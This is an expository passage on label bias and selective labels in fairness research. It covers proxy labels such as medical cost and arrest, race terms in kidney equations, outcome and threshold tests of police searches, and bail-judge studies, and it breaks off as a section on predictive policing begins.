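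Some researchers rely on a weaker condition called irreducibility, which requires that the distribution of features among the negatives is not a mixture that includes the positives' distribution. In the employer's files, all the good workers hold certificates, so the condition would hold only if no poor worker held one. A method that assumed it would conclude that every certificate holder is a good worker and that both groups have a base rate of 50%, which is wrong in both worlds. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out that the condition is also hard to check. Even when it holds, estimates of the base rate may approach the truth arbitrarily slowly as the data grow, according to *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021).

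A sample with trusted labels is more dependable. The employer could choose 100 of B's certificate holders at random and assess their work carefully. It should find about 40 good workers in World 1 and about 80 in World 2, and chance would rarely move either figure by more than 10. This sample would be more useful here than a million extra records of the old kind. But the new assessments must be free of the old bias. If the same managers rate the same people again, they will find about 40 good workers in either world.

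The employer could also compare places where the distortion differs. Suppose it assigns B's certificate holders at random to two branches, and managers record 40% of them as good workers at one branch and 60% at the other. Random assignment makes the true rates about equal, so managers at the first branch must be overlooking good workers. The true rate is at least 60%, so at least 300 of the 500 are good workers. This doesn't determine *b*, because managers at the second branch may be overlooking some too, but it shows that the employer should hire from both groups. The comparison assumes that managers affect only the record, but in the French grocery chain, minority cashiers actually worked more slowly under biased managers.

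An assumption about how the groups compare can sometimes replace new data. Shanmugam and Pierson assume that patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have a condition, whichever group they belong to. They also assume that doctors make no false diagnoses and miss true cases at random within each group. Under these assumptions, they can't identify either group's base rate, but they can recover the ratio between the two because the same unknown factor appears in both and cancels. Using hospital records, they estimated that partner violence was about twice as common among women without an official marital status.

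For the employer, the corresponding assumption is that certificate holders in A and B are equally likely to be good workers. The method would then report equal base rates, which is right in World 2 and wrong in World 1. Shanmugam and Pierson provide two checks for bad assumptions: comparing their model's fit with that of a less restricted model, and testing calibration to the recorded diagnoses in each group. The employer's records would pass both checks in both worlds. Shanmugam and Pierson acknowledge that no such check can prove anything about the true outcomes. One plausible failure of the assumption does produce a predictable error. If the group with more true cases also has a higher true rate at the same symptoms, the method understates the gap. In World 1, it would give a ratio of 1 when the true ratio is 2.

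### Methods against spurious correlations

Machine-learning researchers have many methods to stop models relying on spurious correlations. In a standard example, an image classifier recognises cows by the grass behind them. One remedy is to give more weight to pictures where this shortcut fails, such as a cow on a beach. That works because someone has correctly labelled the beach picture as a cow. With label bias, the labels are wrong in just the cases that matter. In World 2, half of B's good workers appear in the file as poor workers, and giving those records more weight would reinforce the error.

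Other methods look for patterns that hold in every environment, such as every hospital or every branch of a firm. They need the distortion to differ between environments. If managers at every branch overlook half of B's good workers, the recorded gap is the same everywhere and looks real. These methods might also discard a real gap if it varies between branches, for instance because local schools differ.

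A developer can instead leave group membership out of the model. A model trained this way on the employer's records would give every certificate holder a score of 60%, since the records list 600 of the 1,000 as good workers. The true rates are 80% in A and 40% in B in World 1, and 80% in both groups in World 2, so the score is wrong for everyone in either world. Ignoring group may still be a good policy, but the developer has to justify it on grounds other than the records, which would be the same whether or not the gap is real.

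### Reporting a range

Analysts often cannot determine *b*, but they can say roughly how large it might be. Sensitivity analysis calculates how far the conclusion could change across a range of possible errors. The table of values for group B is a small example.

Fogliato and colleagues did this for COMPAS. For simplicity, they assumed that the arrest records were complete for black defendants but missed some white reoffenders. They then considered the case where white defendants really reoffended as often as black defendants, which requires that about 12% of all white defendants reoffended without an arrest. The error rates for white defendants depend on whether these hidden reoffenders had high or low scores, so each can only be given as a range. Applied to ProPublica's rounded figures, their formulas give an actual false positive rate of between 4% and 29% for white defendants, compared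 with 45% for black defendants. The false negative rate would be between 37% and 60%, compared with 28%. On these assumptions, equal rates of offending would not have removed the disparity in either measure, and for most distributions of the hidden reoffenders across scores, the disparities would be larger than the recorded ones.

Northpointe's defence of COMPAS is also sensitive to missing arrests. The scores passed a statistical test of calibration by race, but in the worst case they would fail if just 20 white reoffenders, all with a score of eight, had escaped arrest. When Fogliato and colleagues limited the hidden share at each score to about 10%, it took 30. Missing arrests could have the reverse effect on a tool that they built from Pennsylvania sentencing data. It appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but it could have been well calibrated to actual offending if as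 few as 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, turned this approach into a general tool. The user draws a diagram of what causes what, including the suspected distortion, and limits how large the distortion can be, such as "at most 5% of labels are wrong". The software then searches for the smallest and largest values of a fairness measure consistent with the data and the diagram. It handles label errors, selection bias, and policies that affect the outcome, as when a bank charges one group higher interest and so makes its members more likely to default.

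Fawkes and colleagues judged that all 14 of the standard fairness datasets they examined had at least one of these three problems, and that about 60% had all three. In one test, they trained a model to satisfy equalized odds on Adult, a dataset often used to predict income. With at most 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, the violation of equalized odds could be as large as the measure allows. The true violation may be much smaller, but the test result alone is not enough to rule out the worst case.

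Across the datasets, predictive parity was the most sensitive measure and demographic parity, which doesn't use labels, was the least. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also relies on the fact that demographic parity doesn't use labels. It studies the trade-off between fairness and accuracy when some outcomes are missing. If fairness is measured by demographic parity, the missing outcomes create uncertainty only about accuracy.

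Wide ranges tempt analysts to add assumptions. When Fawkes and colleagues assumed that errors in the COMPAS labels depended only on a defendant's race and true outcome, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single number. They warn that an unrealistic assumption of this kind gives a false sense of security, and advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and see which added ones affect the result most. In the earlier hiring example, the software missed 25% of B's recorded good workers but at least 53% of its actual good workers. An analyst who assumed that managers overlook good workers regardless of their features would have reported 25%, with no range.

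## When the recorded label measures the wrong thing

The employer could find out which situation it faces by reassessing some of its workers. Researchers in medicine and criminal justice have done something similar by comparing the usual proxy with a second measurement. A proxy can suggest a false difference between groups or hide a real one. If two groups are equally ill but one gets less treatment, their medical bills will differ. If one group is sicker but gets less treatment for the same illness, the two groups' bills may look alike.

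### Medical spending as a proxy for illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose candidates. The intended outcome is a patient's future need for care, but the recorded label in one widely used algorithm was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, a figure insurers already hold.

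In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied this algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients, along with the patients' later costs, diagnoses and test results. The algorithm did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

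The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost, but not when judged by illness. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic selection, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. Laboratory results also showed that, at any given score, black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

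The two results are consistent because the hospital's black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for specialists and planned surgery, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. An algorithm that predicts these costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill black patients are.

In this case the proxy hid most of a real difference. Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients but cost only 12% more. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so a correction that enforced demographic parity, selecting both groups at the same rate, would have removed some Black patients from a programme that already gave them too few places.

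The study's best-known figure, that removing the bias would raise the black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues swapped white patients just above the threshold with black patients just below it whenever the black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, aptly describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing", but they attribute the whole rise to replacing the cost label. The swaps relied on how ill each patient turned out to be, information that no algorithm has in advance.

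In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of changing the label. They trained three algorithms in the same way on the same patients, except that each predicted a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients each one scored highest.

| Label used in training | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
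| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the black share, without a fairness constraint or the use of race. It also made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme exists to save money. Doctors' judgement raised the share much less. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% black, compared with 18.3% if people had been picked at random from the same score bands.

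The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A trial label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues were then still working with the company on a version for general use. Seven years later, Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress in a KFF podcast interview, *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026).

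The study can't show how much of the spending gap came from poverty, from distrust of doctors or from how doctors treat black patients. It also relies on the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for illness, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances of a diagnosis. If black patients see doctors less often for the same illness, the count understates how ill they are, and the true gap at equal scores is larger than one condition.

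### Arrest as a proxy for offending

COMPAS and similar tools use a new arrest as the label for a new offence, because nobody can observe all offending. Victims often see the offender, so their accounts are the closest thing to an independent measurement of offending.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violent crimes was close to that of the offenders whom victims described in a national household survey. This suggests that the racial gap in violent arrests mostly reflects a gap in violent offending, whatever the causes of that gap.

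The agreement does not extend to crimes that police find mainly through their own patrols, such as drug and traffic offences. There is ample evidence that members of racial minorities run a higher risk of arrest for these crimes. In Seattle, for example, researchers used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that black people who delivered drugs were arrested at a higher rate than white people who did, because police were concentrated in certain areas. A gap in drug arrests is therefore likely to exaggerate any gap in offending.

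Even for violent crime, totals can roughly agree because errors cancel out. Fogliato and colleagues looked for such errors in reports that police agencies in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They used about 3.5 million incidents, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white, and calculated how often the offender was arrested.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
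| --- | --- | --- |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For every offence, white offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, although the differences for murder and rape are small. Black people were 76% of the robbers in these reports, but at the arrest rates in the table they would be about 63% of the robbers arrested. Using arrests as a proxy for offending therefore shrinks the gap for robbery, whereas it enlarges the gap for drugs.

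Much of the difference in arrest rates between black and white offenders comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were black. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates, but half of Tennessee's incidents with a black offender took place in Memphis, compared with 5% of those with a white offender. Across the 16 states, the average gap for simple assault was 6 percentage points, less than half the gap in the pooled figures. Some difference usually remained even within a single police agency.

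Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving assaults and robberies when the victims are black, as most victims of black offenders are. Or residents may trust the police less, perhaps because of past mistreatment, and so be less willing to help them. The data do not record how hard the police tried or, in most cases, whether the victim cooperated.

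When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the association between race and arrest became very small for assaults, but white robbers were still clearly more likely to be arrested than black robbers. They warn against reading much into either result, because the size and even the direction of the association changed with the mix of incidents. For example, for rape and simple assault with a black victim, white offenders appeared less likely to be arrested than black offenders.

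These reports are also an imperfect measure. They cover only crimes known to the police, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent incidents. Some agencies may leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates. Victims can misdescribe an offender, police can arrest the wrong person, and the data count most Hispanic people as white. The 16 states do not represent the whole country.

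Still, the evidence is strong enough to cast doubt on any simple adjustment for race. The sensitivity analysis of COMPAS described earlier assumed that police missed some white reoffenders and no black ones. That may be a fair guess for drug crime, but for robbery and assault the incident reports suggest the opposite. A developer who corrected all arrest records in one direction would improve some and make others worse. And whatever the right correction for race, a tool trained on arrests in Tennessee would tend to underestimate the risk of reoffending in Memphis, where an assault is half as likely to lead to an arrest as in Nashville.

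### Why more information can make predictions worse

When the label is biased, giving the model more information, such as where each person lives, can make its predictions more biased.

Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. One person from each neighbourhood has two past arrests. The first has probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. People with unusual records tend to move back towards the average, so suppose these two go on to commit five and seven offences. The first can expect 2.5 new arrests and the second 1.75. The person from the heavily policed area is expected to commit fewer offences but be arrested more often.

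A model that knows only about past arrests gives these two people the same score. If the developer adds the neighbourhood, the model will predict arrests better, but it will rate the wrong person as the greater risk. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this happens. Let *X* be the features that the model already uses, *Z* the extra one, Y the recorded label and Y′ the intended outcome, and let Ŷ be the prediction of Y from both *X* and *Z*. Adding *Z* changes the mean squared error, measured against the intended outcome, by

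*V* − 2*C*,

where *V* is the amount by which *Z* reduces the error in predicting the recorded label, and *C* is the average covariance between Ŷ and Y′ among people with the same *X*. Covariance is positive when two quantities rise and fall together, and negative when one rises as the other falls.

The extra feature helps only when *C* is more than half of *V*. If the label is accurate, *C* equals *V* and the change is −*V*. If *C* is zero or negative, the feature does harm, and it does more harm the better it predicts the label. In the simplest case, where the prediction rises or falls in a straight line with *Z*, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving out any feature that, among people who are otherwise alike, is positively related to the label and negatively related to the intended outcome, or the reverse.

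The developer can calculate *V* from the records but not *C*, which depends on the intended outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later offences. When they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, the model without location did better. When they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, the model with location did better. The study therefore shows only that including location could do harm.

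Their second test checked the results against a better measurement. They used an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released, which imitates the hospital's records while protecting patients' privacy. One model predicted costs from 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. Both models learned from the same biased label. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more black patients. Past spending predicts future spending very well, but it also reflects whatever kept some patients from getting treatment.

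If the errors in the label are random noise, unrelated to any of the features, extra information generally helps, so the usual advice to include everything is sound. But a developer needs a reason to think the errors are of this kind.

### A race term in kidney equations

In the first two cases a group difference entered through the label, but in kidney medicine researchers wrote one into the formula for estimating kidney function. A patient's glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly requires injecting a tracer and timing how quickly it disappears, so doctors usually estimate GFR from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle.

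In the studies behind these equations, black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. So the CKD-EPI equation, published in 2009 and widely used in the United States, multiplied the GFR estimate by 1.159 for black patients. A black patient's estimated kidney function was 16% higher than that of a non-black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine level.

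*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C-Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared this equation and its possible replacements with directly measured GFR. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size. For comparison, doctors generally regard a GFR that stays below 60 for three months as kidney disease.

| Equation | Error for black patients | Error for other patients |
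| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 equation with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation, race term left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New 2021 equation without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The average difference in creatinine was real, but the equation exaggerated it, so these figures don't fully support either side of the argument. If the race term had no basis, leaving it out would have made the estimates for black patients more accurate, but it made them less accurate. However, the term was too large, and roughly two-thirds of it would have fitted these patients better.

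The new equation's errors are about the same size in both groups but in opposite directions, so the difference between the groups' errors is wider than under the old equation (7.5 instead of 3.2). The case for the new equation depends partly on which errors do more harm. An estimate that is too high can delay a diagnosis, a referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list. One that is too low can lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug, or prevent a healthy person from donating a kidney. Another argument for the new equation is that race is a crude social category, and an average difference between groups may be quite wrong for a particular patient.

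A task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the new equation in 2021. The equation raises the estimated number of black Americans with kidney disease and leaves the estimate for other Americans about the same or lower. The US transplant network later barred race-based estimates, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to restore the waiting time black candidates had lost because of the old formula.

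Inker and colleagues also tested a way to avoid much of the trade-off. An equation that added a second blood marker, cystatin C, and left out race gave more accurate estimates and a smaller difference between the groups' errors. The race term had evidently been compensating in part for creatinine's weakness as a proxy. Whether this is true of other race terms has to be checked for each equation. The physician James Diao discusses the race terms for lung function and heart disease risk in *When should race be used in medical algorithms?*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical.

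### Using a better measurement elsewhere

Measuring everyone directly is usually too expensive, but a small set of direct measurements can sometimes correct a much larger set of records. *BaBE* (Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2024) proposes measuring how the proxy relates to the true value in each group in one place, and using the result in another.

Suppose a careful study at one hospital finds that among patients with serious needs, 60% of group A and 40% of group B have high medical costs. Among patients without serious needs, the figure is 10% in both groups. A second hospital knows only its patients' costs, which are high for 20% of A and 16% of B. If *e* is the share of a group with serious needs, then

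- for A, 0.6*e* + 0.1(1 − *e*) = 0.20, so *e* is 20%;
- for B, 0.4*e* + 0.1(1 − *e*) = 0.16, so *e* is also 20%.

The gap in the second hospital's records is spurious. If the recorded figure for B had been 19%, the same calculation would have put B's share at 30%, and the records would have looked equal despite a large difference. Unlike some corrections, the method does not assume that the groups are equal or that they differ.

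The method assumes that the proxy behaves the same way in both places. Binkyte and colleagues argue that this is often reasonable in medicine, where a disease may cause much the same symptoms in two towns even if it is far more common in one. The assumption would fail badly for arrests. Someone who measured the chance of arrest after an assault in Nashville and applied it to Memphis's records would conclude that Memphis had about half as many assaults as it really did.

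The better measurement may have its own faults. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations on documenting medical data, warns that every type of label can be biased, including instrument readings, because instruments may work less well for some groups. A second measurement may also share the faults of the first, as new ratings from the employer's old managers would. Costs and diagnoses both depend on a patient seeing a doctor, so comparing them can miss illness that neither records. A blood test given to a random sample of people, including those who never see a doctor, would be a much stronger check on both.

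## When past decisions determine who appears in the data

A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only by granting it. Judges learn whether a defendant would miss a court date only by releasing the defendant, and police officers learn what is in a car only by searching it. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues examine data of this kind, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. The recorded outcomes, or labels, may all be correct, but they exist only for cases chosen by people whose fairness is often in question.

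The cleanest remedy would be to choose at random whom to lend to, release or search, but few institutions are willing to do this. The problem also affects tests of new software, because the test data come from the same decisions that the software is meant to improve on (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

### How a higher bar improves a group's record

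Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a bank for loans. Loan officers can tell from an interview how likely each person is to repay, but they don't record this. In each group, 400 people have a 90% chance of repaying, 400 have a 70% chance and 200 have a 40% chance, so the true base rate is 72% in both. The officers lend to anyone in A with at least a 60% chance of repaying, but they require at least an 80% chance from applicants in B.

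They therefore lend to 800 people in A, of whom 640 (80%) repay, and to 400 people in B, of whom 360 (90%) repay. The bank's files make B look like the better borrowers, although the two groups are identical. B's base rate looks too high because its weaker applicants are missing from the file, whereas the base rate in the earlier example looked too low because good workers had left before the records began.

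Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this *bias reversal*. They prove that the more a decision-maker discriminates against a group, the higher an algorithm trained on the outcomes of the people selected rates that group. The proof assumes that outcomes are known only for the people selected, and that the decision-maker holds the groups to different standards and acts on information missing from the data. If the loan officers had recorded their impressions, the software could have compared borrowers who made the same impression, and it would have found no difference between A and B.

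The result also depends on what the developer trains the software to predict.

| What the software learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repayment, among people who got a loan | 80% | 90% |
| Whether an officer granted the loan | 80% | 40% |
| Repayment, counting everyone refused as a non-payer | 64% | 36% |
| True base rate | 72% | 72% |

Developers of hiring software often train it on past human decisions, as in the second row, and some medical applications fill in missing outcomes, as in the third. In both rows, the software inherits the officers' prejudice. So the same prejudice in the same bank can make B look better than A or much worse.

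Rambachan and Roth illustrated this with New York's records of police stops from 2008 to 2013, which include over 350,000 searches. They deleted some searches to imitate police forces with more or less bias against black pedestrians, and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the algorithm. As the simulated bias grew, an algorithm trained to predict contraband among the people searched put fewer black pedestrians in the riskier half, while algorithms trained in the other two ways put more there. The first result also implies that if a bank sets a lower bar for a group to help it, the group's record will look worse. Rambachan and Roth assume that the outcome is recorded correctly, which would be false if officers planted evidence on some people or ignored it on others.

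The bank's files also fit a different history. Suppose the officers applied the 60% bar to everybody, and group B consists of 400 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 600 with a 40% chance. The officers would again lend to 400 people in B, of whom 360 would repay. In this history the bank is even-handed, and B's true base rate is 60%, 12 points below A's. Both histories produce identical files, and B is not more likely than A to repay in either one.

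### Comparing hit rates

Economists and criminologists have long used results like these to look for discrimination. One test, called benchmarking, compares how often each group gets a loan or is searched, but it can't distinguish prejudice from a real difference in how many people in each group qualify. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing how successful the decisions were for each group instead, which is now called the *outcome test*.

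By this reasoning, a police officer searches a driver when the chance of finding contraband seems high enough. If the officer uses the same threshold for everyone, the least suspicious drivers searched in each group should be about equally likely to be carrying contraband. So if searches of one group find contraband less often, the officer is probably searching that group on weaker evidence. With loans the direction is reversed, since a higher repayment rate in one group suggests that the lender set a higher threshold for that group.

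The last step is weak because the bar concerns the least suspicious driver whom the officer would still search, while the hit rate is an average over all the drivers searched, including the very suspicious. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell which is which. They search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50% of the time, so the outcome test wrongly indicates discrimination against black drivers. This problem is called *infra-marginality*. The bank example has the same problem. Under the outcome test, the repayment rates of 90% and 80% would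 imply that officers demand more of group B, which is true in the first history and false in the second.

The outcome test can even get the direction of discrimination wrong. Simoiu and colleagues describe two hypothetical groups of drivers, red and blue. Police search 71% of red drivers and find contraband on 39% of those searched, while for blue drivers the figures are 64% and 44%. These numbers could arise if police search red drivers whose chance of carrying contraband is above 30% but use a threshold of 35% for blue drivers, which would discriminate against red drivers. If risk varies more among blue drivers, the numbers are equally consistent with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers. Police would then be discriminating against blue drivers, although both benchmarking and the outcome test would indicate discrimination against red drivers.

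Such differences in spread are plausible. If innocent members of one group expect the police to mistreat them, they may act as nervously as the guilty, making it harder for officers to tell who is guilty. A gap in hit rates therefore does not identify a double standard unless we know something about how risk is spread within each group. The outcome test also does not estimate base rates, because it uses only the drivers whom officers chose to search.

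### Estimating the bar itself

Simoiu and colleagues proposed a *threshold test*, which estimates the bar and the spread of risk together. In their model, each stopped driver has a probability *p* of carrying contraband, and the officer can judge *p*. Among stopped drivers of one race in one police department, *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 defined by an average and a measure of spread. The officer searches if *p* is above a bar *t*, which may differ by race and department, and a search finds contraband with probability *p*.

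This model has three unknowns for each combination of race and department: the average, the spread and the bar. The records contain two numbers for each combination, a search rate and a hit rate, so four racial groups and 100 departments give 1,200 unknowns but only 800 numbers. Simoiu and colleagues therefore assume that the average and the spread each combine a part that depends only on race with one that depends only on the department, which reduces the unknowns to 606. They also pull the estimates for departments with few stops towards the state average.

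They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated bar for a search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for black and white drivers are close, yet the estimated bar for black drivers is only about half as high. In 42 of the 100 departments, benchmarking and the outcome test disagreed about whether black or white drivers were the victims. One was Raleigh, where police searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of their searches of black drivers and 13% of their searches of white drivers. The outcome test implies that Raleigh's police were biased against white drivers. The threshold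 test puts the bar at 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which implies the opposite. One reason for the higher hit rate among black drivers may be searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband. Stops of black drivers were three times as likely to lead to such a search, and about half of these searches find contraband.

In Simoiu and colleagues' checks, the model reproduced the real search and hit rates well, and when they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, they found little "discrimination". The racial gap remained when they analysed different years, times of day and age groups separately. When they counted only searches based on probable cause, a stricter legal standard, the estimated bars were 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for black drivers. The estimates depend heavily on which searches are counted,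 so the finding that officers set a lower bar for black and Hispanic drivers is better supported than any estimate of how much lower it is.

Some innocent explanations remain. Officers may search everyone on weaker evidence in heavily policed districts, where a search takes less time, and black drivers may pass through those districts more often. Officers may also accept weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious crime, and the records don't list what they suspected. Other researchers have used the test despite these gaps, and *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) reports that it had soon covered tens of millions of stops across the United States.

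Unlike the outcome test, the threshold test estimates how often drivers of each race carry contraband. But these estimates are weak evidence that a difference in base rates is real. Police searched only about 4% of the drivers they stopped, so the estimates for the other 96% come from the assumed shape of the curve. The estimates also cover only drivers whom police chose to stop.

### Judges assigned almost at random

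Courts offer a better opportunity, because chance often determines which judge hears a case. In New York City, bail judges work rotating shifts, and most defendants come before whichever judge is on duty shortly after their arrest. Judges in the same court and period therefore see much the same mix of defendants, but some release far more of them than others.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used this to study 595,186 cases before 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of black defendants. Comparing cases from the same court and period reduced this gap from 7.2 to 6.8 percentage points. Arnold and colleagues wanted to know how much of the gap would remain when comparing white and black defendants with the same true risk of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again if released).

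No one can observe this risk for a defendant who stays in jail, but the researchers needed only its average for each race to compare release rates. If 34.6% of white defendants would commit misconduct when released, 65.4% would not. In the records, 56.3% of all white defendants were released and committed no misconduct. On that assumption, judges released 56.3/65.4, or 86%, of the white defendants who would not commit misconduct. The table gives the same calculation for both races, using the unadjusted figures.

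| | White defendants | Black defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Released, then committed misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate among those who would | 59% | 53% |

White defendants were more likely to be released in both of the last two rows. Weighting those rows by their shares of all defendants gives a gap of about 4.7 points. With the adjustment for court and period, Arnold and colleagues estimate it at 4.2 points, or 62% of the total gap of 6.8 points. The other 38% reflects a real difference in the risk of misconduct, as the courts record it.

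The estimates in the third row are extrapolated. Judges see a typical mix of defendants, so if one released everybody, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be the true average. No judge in New York does this, but some release around 90%. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, fitted a curve for each race, and extended each curve to a release rate of 100%.

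The choice of curve matters somewhat. With a straight line, the estimated true risk is 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for black defendants, and unequal treatment at equal risk accounts for 79% of the release gap. The 62% figure comes from a more flexible curve and is the lowest of the three estimates. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to a prediction of misconduct that they could calculate for every defendant, including those in jail, and the resulting estimates came close to the known averages.

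Arnold and colleagues also estimated the gap without a curve. If a judge releases 90% of defendants, the outcomes of only 10% are unknown, so the true average can't be far from the average among those released. They found that the gap at equal risk is between 4 and 7 points using release rates of 90%, and between 2 and 9 points using rates of 80%. With white risk at 34.6%, black risk would have to be 51.6% for the gap to disappear, a difference in risk of 17 points, which is nearly twice their largest estimate of that difference.

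The design assumes that assignment is close to random and that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. Both assumptions seem reasonable here. Whether the 4.2 points should count as discrimination is more debatable. The measure includes open prejudice, but it also includes the accurate use of race as a sign of risk, which an outcome test would miss, and reliance on criminal records by judges who ignore race. If police have been quicker to arrest black people in the past, a judge who relies on records will unintentionally release black defendants less often than white defendants of equal risk. When Arnold and colleagues adjusted for criminal records and charges, the gap at equal risk fell from 4.2 to 3.5 points. They prefer the larger figure because they see the records as one of the ways in which the unequal treatment comes about. Someone who thinks judges are entitled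 to rely on a defendant's record would prefer the smaller one.

This study comes closer than the police studies to separating a distorted comparison from a real difference, because it estimates both from the same data. It finds evidence of both. But the real difference is in the recorded label, which includes new arrests and so has the faults of arrest as a proxy. Arnold and colleagues also stress that the difference need not be innate, and that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods or discrimination in housing and work could have produced it.

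The same approach can improve an algorithm. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), a conventional risk score trained on released defendants rated black defendants 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same true risk. The researchers estimated how much each input, such as past convictions, differed between black and white defendants of equal risk, and subtracted that difference before training. This removed the disparity in the scores. The new model also had a 12.1% lower mean squared error than the conventional one, because it accounted for the defendants whom judges had detained.

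In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between judges for another purpose, to compare software with human decisions. Their method, *contraction*, starts with the most lenient judge's cases, most of which have known outcomes. The software picks more people to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers then compare the misconduct rates. This avoids guessing what the people in jail would have done. The method can show whether the software or the judge makes fewer mistakes at a given release rate, but it does not estimate a group's true base rate.

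### When predictions produce their own data

In all these cases, the decisions came before the analysis. In predictive policing, software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, police patrol those places more heavily, and the crimes they find there are used to make the next forecast.

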